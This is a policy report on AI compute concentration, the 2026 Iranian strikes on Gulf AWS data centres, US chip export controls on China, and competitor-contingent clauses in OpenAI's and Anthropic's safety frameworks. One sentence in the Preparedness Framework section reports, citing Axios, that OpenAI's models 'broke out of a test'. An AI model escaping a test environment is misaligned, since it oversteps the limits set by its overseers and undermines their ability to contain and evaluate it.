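The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that this was probably less than half of the world's working supply. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as social media recommendation systems and models for biology or robotics. The share held by OpenAI and Anthropic is rising. If the two had 20% between them and grew a third faster than the world total, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Rivals also rent computing power to each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre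 in Memphis that xAI, now SpaceXAI, had built for itself.

Epoch estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The 72% is separate from the hyperscalers' 71%, since American companies own many data centres abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

A third figure, that the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing power, is widely quoted. It is the American share of the computing power in known clusters, the large groups of connected chips whose location and performance researchers could establish. *Compute Power by Geography*, from the anonymous data site Visuals for Humans, shows how such a figure is calculated. It starts with 786 clusters, keeps the 482 with enough information, and arrives at 77.6% for the United States and 10.8% for China.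 But the list covers only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because so much of China's infrastructure is opaque. The customs estimate is close to 75%, which makes a figure of around three quarters more believable, but the customs estimate is the better one to cite.

### The narrow points upstream

Chip production is even more concentrated than chip ownership. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The manufacturer mounts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that wires them together, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how few companies can do each job. TSMC of Taiwan makes the logic dies and does the packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung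 of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the memory.

Four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) take 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging, and in the second half of 2025 they took nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. They used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers, because phones and personal computers need those too. AI companies short of logic wafers can therefore outbid phone makers, but a memory shortage lasts until manufacturers add production lines. Epoch expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027.

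A war over Taiwan would stop much of this production. In the worst of its five scenarios, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a conflict between the United States and China would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output (Insurance Journal, 2026). Existing data centres would keep running, but the supply of new chips would collapse. Countries and companies that already had large stocks of chips would keep their lead, and others would find it very hard to catch up.

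Some analysts believe this dependence protects Taiwan, since China would damage its own economy by attacking. Lawfare discusses how American export controls may be weakening this "silicon shield", because the less access China has to Taiwan's best chips, the less it loses if production stops. Yet Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply disruption as the United States, so the shield has probably not disappeared.

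The war with Iran also put some pressure on Taiwan. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas supply, and Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas. TSMC uses around 8% of the island's power. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) nevertheless considered an interruption to chip production unlikely. TSMC's 2024 electricity bill was less than 3% of its revenue, so it could pay far more for power and still make a profit.

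### The strikes of 1 March 2026

At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS data centre, this one in Bahrain, the same morning.

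AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from putting out the fires. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. RUSI calls the strikes the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. Data centres on both sides of the war in Ukraine had been attacked before, but none of those attacks had disrupted a major American technology company's services.

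The strikes hit general cloud facilities, which Epoch classes as non-AI data centres. Nobody lost a frontier model or a training run. The strikes are evidence about how well large computing sites withstand attack, and only indirectly about AI development.

### Iran's reasons and the question of military use

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. This does not fit easily with RUSI's account that debris damaged the site. RUSI does think it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the two sites in the Emirates, because Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, saying it attacked Amazon for supporting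 the American military.

The American military uses AWS. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Kahn also cites press reports that the military used Anthropic's model Claude, running on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran. It is unknown whether any of this work ran in the damaged buildings, and AWS declined to comment. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew, because cloud companies do not publish customer lists and can move work between regions.

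If Iran was guessing, it could have had little confidence that the strikes would weaken American forces. RUSI suggests other motives that would make sense even then. The strikes hurt the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, imposed costs on prominent American companies and made ordinary people feel the war's effects by leaving them unable to pay for things.

Uncertainty about what a data centre is doing also matters legally. The law of war protects a data centre that serves only civilians, but one that also does military work can be a lawful target, though only if the expected military advantage outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker that doesn't know what the building is used for cannot soundly make that comparison. Mixing military and civilian work in one cloud may therefore expose civilian customers to a risk of attack that they have no way to know about.

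Tasnim, another Iranian news agency, later published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia as well as AWS. Iran then attacked Oracle data centres in the region. The Revolutionary Guard also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI with a planned initial capacity of about one gigawatt. The data centres OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 had a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, so this threat, unlike the March strikes, was aimed at frontier AI.

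### What Amazon could not recover

On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three sites in the Emirates. Data stored only in those places was lost. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports AWS's statement that most customers had been able to resume operations in other regions, using backups or data that was still accessible. AWS said it was working to replace the damaged infrastructure but gave no date.

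Some of the loss may have happened after March. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, says that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months after the drones did, and that Iranian state media then declared the site destroyed.

The losses exposed a weakness in the way cloud companies protect data. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power and cooling. A customer who keeps copies in several zones can survive a fire or a power cut at one of them. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together about once in a million months. But an enemy can choose to hit several zones on the same morning, so the failures are no longer independent. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent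 Customer Data Loss* points out that keeping copies in different zones of the same region is not enough when an attack damages several of its sites.

### Whether the strikes achieved their aim

Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and failed. The region still had cheap energy, state funds willing to invest for decades, and a location close to users in South Asia and East Africa. Officials said they would continue with their plans, and Brookfield, a large investment company, confirmed a $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

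That was in May, and the evidence since then is less favourable. By September, AWS had told its customers to move elsewhere, and OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its share of the Emirates' planned five-gigawatt campus, more than a year after the announcement. The lease could have stalled for other reasons. Epoch also disputes part of Soliman's case, citing a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who found that energy costs more in the Emirates than in the United States.

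It is too early to say that Iran failed to deter investment, but there is no public sign that the strikes weakened the American military. They did lasting harm to Amazon and its customers. The effect on AI as a whole was small, since Epoch doubts that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres. Losing Gulf investment in AI companies might matter more than losing the buildings, but that investment is also modest compared with the hyperscalers' own spending.

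### Arguments for and against concentration

AWS customers recovered from the March strikes partly because their provider was big enough to have working regions in other parts of the world, and could move them there. A small local company with all its data centres in Bahrain could not have done this. The damage came from keeping data in one place, and a single large owner can spread its data centres over several continents, so the strikes are not a simple argument against concentrated ownership.

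Dependence on a few owners carries different dangers. A faulty software update or a break-in to a provider's central controls could affect sites worldwide at once, and the Gulf strikes did not test this. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) also warns that a government may lose its ability to protect national security if any AI provider becomes too big to fail. Four of the five hyperscalers already hold the Pentagon's cloud contract, and officials may hesitate to penalise a company that runs military systems for them.

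RUSI also finds that most states cannot say which critical services rely on which cloud infrastructure, or where that infrastructure is located. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, interviewed senior officials around the world about such choke points and told Kahn that "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way."

However, CNAS points out that a decentralised market would make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on safety practices. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, rules for a handful of cloud companies could affect them too. CNAS suggests attaching basic safety and security conditions to approvals for new AI infrastructure. This benefit of concentration goes mainly to the United States, where most of the owners of computing power have their headquarters. The Emirates and Bahrain hosted Amazon's data centres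 but had much less influence over the company.

Concentrating compute in a few sites makes it easier to guard, but it also makes each site a more valuable target. Some frontier developers depend heavily on one or two sites. At the end of 2025, two neighbouring data centres in Memphis held about 90% of SpaceXAI's compute, and a single Amazon campus in Indiana held around 40% of Anthropic's. These sites are much farther from any likely enemy than Bahrain is, but they could still be sabotaged. This vulnerability would also help a state deter a rival by threatening its data centres.

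These points make a clearer case for spreading out the sites than for breaking up the owners. But a government gains little from having few owners unless it finds out what they run and where.

### Hardening, dispersal and legal status

Most data-centre security consists of fences, cameras and guards meant to keep out intruders on the ground. Much of the essential equipment stands in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes that destroying some of the chillers can take a site offline. Builders can add spare cooling and power, raise earth banks around the buildings or put them underground, as the Emirates is considering.

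Air defence is another possibility. Soliman reports that from the start of the war to 6 May, 150 of 2,201 Iranian ballistic missiles and 253 of 5,208 drones hit something, so defences stopped roughly 95%. He concludes that defending data centres is feasible. But more than 400 weapons still got through, and a few were enough to disable Amazon's sites. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting past the defences, an attacker who sends 20 at one data centre has about a 64% chance of at least one hit.

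Gulf governments could put interceptors around each large campus or rely on the national systems that protect cities. Soliman expects national coverage to cost more, because a country is harder to defend than a single point. But defending each campus becomes expensive if there are many, which is the main drawback of dispersal. Dispersal also suits cloud services better than training frontier models, which is easiest when the chips are close together.

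Keeping copies in another country is probably the cheapest way to protect data. Ukraine kept public services running under Russian attack partly by using foreign clouds, and Estonia stores copies of state records abroad in a "data embassy". Many governments have instead been trying to keep data at home, on the theory that it is safest there. RUSI sees the strikes as a challenge to that theory, but storing data abroad with an American company is also risky now that Iran has named such companies as targets.

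The EU, Britain and the United States already treat data centres as critical or essential infrastructure, which can give officials a basis for demanding information and minimum standards of protection. RUSI leaves open whether states should require physical defences at foreign-owned sites, and what the companies should owe in return. In the Gulf, host governments often supply the capital for hyperscalers' projects, so the companies stand to lose less in an attack and have less reason to pay for defences themselves.

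## American controls on AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

The United States can limit another country's computing power because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and foreign factories use American technology to make them. It began doing this to China on a large scale in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

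### Scores, licences and country lists

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs up to about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporting a data-centre chip to China requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. BIS also divides TPP by the chip's area to get a "performance density", which stops designers from avoiding the control with small, fast chips that customers could combine.

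When a chip needs an export licence, the chance of approval depends on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse almost every application, while under case-by-case review they may approve some. The government can therefore allow or block sales to a country without changing the list of controlled chips. The rules also vary by destination and are strictest for Country Group D:5, a list of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China.

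Many of these chips never enter the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and other companies build them into servers elsewhere in Asia. BIS controls their export through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain foreign-made goods made with American technology or software, or with equipment based on it. The rule covers practically every advanced AI chip that TSMC makes.

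### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 controls applied to advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). At first a chip needed a licence only if it both calculated quickly and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a version of its H100 chip with the same calculating speed but slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

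In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and added one for performance density. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the package as an effort to close loopholes in the previous year's rules. From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) restated this requirement. The restatement suggests that some exporters had been treating a Chinese company's office in, say, Singapore as a local customer.

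In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls further up the supply chain. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS added or revised 16 categories covering high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and related technology, and claimed jurisdiction over more goods made outside the United States. BIS wanted to make it harder for countries of concern to produce advanced chips themselves, which a limit on finished chips cannot do.

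The Biden administration's last step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries and placed new controls on some model weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule.

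### The reversals on the H20 and H200

Nvidia had meanwhile designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a TPP just under 2,400. It calculates much more slowly than an H100 but reads its memory faster. That makes it poor for training large models but quite good for running them, which often depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed. TPP does not measure memory speed, so the H20 was legal to export.

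| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | Licence required since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.35 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | Licence required since April 2025, with approvals from August |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it also needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. It reversed this in July, and in August it agreed to approve sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The same day, the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network accused of trying to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

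BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the December decision into effect in January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. Under the rule, exports must not divert factory capacity from American customers, buyers must show adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must verify each product's performance. The change was still large, because an H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which the same administration had stopped Nvidia from selling to China nine months earlier.

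### Renting what China could not buy

Chinese companies could use chips without importing them, by renting computing power from cloud companies. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the AI Diffusion Rule, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. This was legal because BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Renting could also give a Chinese developer access to newer chips than it could lawfully buy.

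In November 2026 the administration restricted this practice. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres, wherever they are, if they provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion.

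Under its official text, the rule took effect when it was published in the *Federal Register* on 19 November 2026. Press accounts differ on the timing. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported on 16 November that the rule applied immediately, while Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences. The 90-day period, which ends on 17 February 2027, applies to data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on a large scale. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), they must obtain a licence by then or "face future export restrictions".

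The threshold for "significant" compute is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. This is low enough that DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have reached 2.7 times the threshold. The total includes data centres that share workloads and data as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites and run finished models on them, but it would find it hard to train one very large model that way.

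BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. Companies like ByteDance both run recommenders and develop frontier models, often on the same kinds of chips. A data centre operator that relies on this exemption would need to know what its customer's programs are doing, but cloud companies usually avoid checking this.

A separate exemption lets American companies send chips to their sites in the five added countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments, while a Malaysian or Brazilian competitor has to apply for one. This difference makes sense as a precaution against smuggling, but it also favours the hyperscalers, which already own most of the world's AI compute.

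Chip factories already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise. The new rule also gives designers from restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control category for model weights, but the Commerce Department had already applied export law to AI models in another way in June 2026.

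The rental control's main weakness may be that it depends on exporters knowing how a buyer will use the chips. BIS can threaten to cut off a data centre that ignores the rule, but the threat will worry an operator that wants to expand more than one that already has plenty of chips. The rented chips at least remain outside China, where the operator can switch off a customer's access, which nobody can do with an H200 sold under the January policy.

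### Megaspeed, smuggling and Congress

Smugglers usually order servers through a company in a country with easier access to chips, then send them on to China. The most prominent suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. In a joint statement reported by ABC News, the Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

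Singapore's government confirmed that it had looked into possible false declarations for servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Malaysia is investigating too. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. In an unusually frank announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule.

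Members of Congress want controls that an administration cannot easily relax. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export law to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, having Commerce track chips after sale, and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. ABC News still described the Senate measures as proposals in mid-November 2026. Supporters often try to attach such measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but this does not always work. In 2025 the Senate's version would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips, but negotiators removed the provision before the final vote.

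### What the controls have done to Chinese computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies have just over 5% of world compute, or a little over a million H100-equivalents. Anthropic alone had about as much available at the end of 2025. Including Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips would raise the Chinese total by about 60%, to about 1.7 million, which is close to Epoch's figure for OpenAI.

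Large Chinese sites are also small by American standards. The one at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI had about seven times as many at its two neighbouring data centres in Memphis, and Anthropic about six times as many at a single campus in Indiana.

It is harder to say how much of this gap the controls caused. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other newly restricted countries had been providing 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept buying at close to that rate, its share of world compute would be several times larger. But American companies have increased their spending so quickly that China's share might have fallen anyway. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Without the controls, Chinese developers would presumably have bought many more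 chips.

Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, has not filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, they would have added 1% to the world's stock. Some private estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had obtained a large, one-off supply of logic dies from TSMC through an intermediary.

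Memory is the tighter limit, because none of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory is Chinese. Chinese companies stockpiled it before the December 2024 controls and have since had to draw on those stocks while domestic producers learned to make it. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next chips would use memory of its own design, but the announcement does not show that the company can make millions of units.

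### China's response

China has retaliated with controls on materials. The day after the United States issued its December 2024 rule, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in electronics and weapons. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own. On 9 October China announced broad limits on exports of rare earths, the metals needed for powerful magnets. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended those limits and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) describes. BIS later extended its suspension of the rule to 10 January 2027.

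China has also restricted its own companies' purchases from Nvidia. In July 2025, just after the US government allowed H20 sales to resume, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials then discouraged companies from ordering it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, even though licences were available again. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents not to admit the H200 either, although the government later approved some orders.

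These limits are puzzling if China is short of compute. Chinese leaders may accept a shortage now to give Huawei and other domestic suppliers a guaranteed market, or they may have been bargaining for better chips. In either case, China may not buy the chips that the United States allows companies to sell.

### A lead as time for safety work

BIS justifies the controls by the threat that foreign actors could pose with advanced computing. A separate argument for the controls is that they make an AI catastrophe less likely, because if Chinese developers are well behind, American ones can take longer over testing and safety research without being overtaken. This reasoning matches the Armstrong model, in which the leader becomes more cautious as its lead grows.

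A large lead in compute may give only a modest lead in time. If Chinese developers could spend just a tenth as much on a training run as American ones, they would reach today's American level of spending in about 22 months, because the cost of the largest runs has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had actually trailed the best American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. Distillation and published research let followers catch up cheaply, and chip controls do little to stop either.

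A seven-month lead is plenty of time to test a finished model, but not much for research problems that have been open for years. In Gan's illustrative model, the pace that is best for the labs as a group takes more than four years longer than a race, so a seven-month lead would cover only a small part of the difference.

The more serious difficulty is that chip controls do not give any American company a lead over the others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025, and neither can pause for seven months just because DeepSeek is behind. A lead over China is useful for safety mainly if the American government makes all the leading companies slow down together. It helps there by weakening the objection that domestic rules would let China win the race.

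Officials have not generally talked about giving up some of the American lead in AI to allow more caution. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", without suggesting that any of that lead be given up.

### Rivalry and self-sufficiency

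Critics argue that the controls make the rivalry more hostile and push China to build an industry that the United States cannot influence. The retaliation over minerals supports the first point, since it closely followed American measures. Still, the hostility has not prevented diplomacy. In November 2024, after two years of chip controls, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump expected his November 2026 meeting with Xi to be their third of the year.

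Diplomacy may be weakening the controls. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed the restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Affiliates Rule became part of a bargain over rare earths. Officials may be right to make such bargains, but an American lead that depends on trade negotiations is a poor basis for a long safety programme.

Critics reasonably argue that the controls help China become self-sufficient by shifting demand to its own chipmakers. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero, leaving domestic suppliers to serve Chinese buyers. However, China had made chip independence a national goal by 2015, years before the controls, and it discouraged purchases of H20s even when they were available. Selling China more chips would probably slow its push for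 self-sufficiency but not end it.

Banning the sale of Nvidia's chips to China gives Huawei customers, while banning the sale of memory and manufacturing equipment makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. The case for selling chips to keep China dependent is therefore strongest if the equipment controls stay in place. It also requires the supply of chips to be reliable. The sudden halt to H20 sales in April 2025 showed Chinese companies that Washington could cut them off at any time, and allowing sales again three months later was unlikely to reassure them.

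If China builds a complete supply chain, the controls will have lengthened the American lead for some years but reduced American influence later. Whether that is better for safety overall depends on when the most dangerous systems arrive. The lead now should matter most to someone who expects them by 2030, while someone who expects them in the 2040s should worry more that China will have its own chips and less reason to accept limits on how it uses them.

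### Spending the lead on speed

American developers might also use their advantage to develop AI faster. The supply of AI chips is limited, mainly by memory, so most chips that China cannot buy go to another customer, often an American cloud company. The January 2026 rule explicitly favors customers in the United States by protecting factory capacity for them. The controls therefore slow Chinese developers and probably speed up American ones a little.

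Extra compute could also improve safety if the firms have few enough competitors, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. It is unclear whether five large American developers are few enough, and outsiders cannot check because companies publish too little about how they divide their compute.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The United States started it mainly out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet the project continued at full speed, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of the few who left. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was still at war with Japan. But by then the project had its own momentum and new purposes, and AI companies with investors to repay have even more reasons to keep going once a foreign rival falls behind.

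A better test would be whether developers spend longer on testing when their lead over China grows and less when it shrinks. Researchers could look at testing times around Chinese releases that surprised the industry, such as DeepSeek's in January 2025. If testing times depended instead on when American competitors released models, chip controls would have little effect on developers' caution unless the government also set domestic rules.

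## Safety commitments that give way when a rival moves faster

AI developers publish safety frameworks partly to bind themselves in advance to rules for when they will hold a model back, in case competition later makes them careless. But a developer that keeps its rules regardless of its rivals may fall behind, so some have made their rules depend partly on what rivals do. OpenAI did this in April 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026. Between those dates, a Pentagon strategy applied similar reasoning to military AI.

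### OpenAI's clause on less careful developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training create a known biological threat. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

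The exception, headed "Marginal risk", applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It reasons that the other developer's system would make the world more dangerous and leave OpenAI's safeguards less able to reduce the risk. OpenAI must still judge that lowering its requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

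A committee of OpenAI's leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. The company must publicly acknowledge any adjustment and share information to support its claim to be more careful than its rival. No outsider has to confirm that the trigger has occurred.

These conditions are stricter than critics sometimes suggest. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, criticised the clause. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system, and it gives the conditions in the next sentence.

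The condition about overall risk is still weaker than it looks, because the more dangerous a rival's model is, the less any relaxation by OpenAI adds to the total in proportion. Suppose a rival's poorly protected model creates a 4% chance of severe harm and OpenAI's well-protected one adds 1%. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and its contribution doubles to 2%, the total rises from about 5% to about 6%. Without the rival, the same change would have doubled the total.

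Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions outside the marginal-risk clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards that other developers apply. OpenAI's duty to acknowledge an adjustment applies only under the marginal-risk clause. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a routine finding that OpenAI's own are sufficient, and the public might never learn how much they affected the decision.

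The 2025 text still seems to apply, though probably not for much longer. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, alongside a new document on legal requirements. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company used the framework on 1 September to give a model a Critical rating for the first time. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was by then already rewriting the framework after its models broke out of a test. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described the successor rules as work in progress. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the marginal-risk clause.

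### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, took almost the opposite approach. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and set required precautions for each level. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures. This condition depended on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, regardless of what rivals did. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

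Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed that commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the policy institute GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and those that paused would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

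The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists can differ widely. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not get past the safeguards or steal the model. It expects this to require roughly level 4 on RAND's security scale, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. For its own models, it promises to cover more cases with protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons. For AI that can automate AI research, it says it cannot guarantee any particular level of safety by acting alone.

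Some promises now depend on what competitors do. An appendix lists scenarios in which Anthropic would hold itself to stricter rules, including one where it is in the lead. *TIME* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that there was a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must therefore judge its position in the race as well as examine its own models, which was all the old trigger required. OpenAI and Google are so close that it may seldom be sure it is leading.

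Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body set up to protect the company's public mission, must both explicitly approve the risk assessment.

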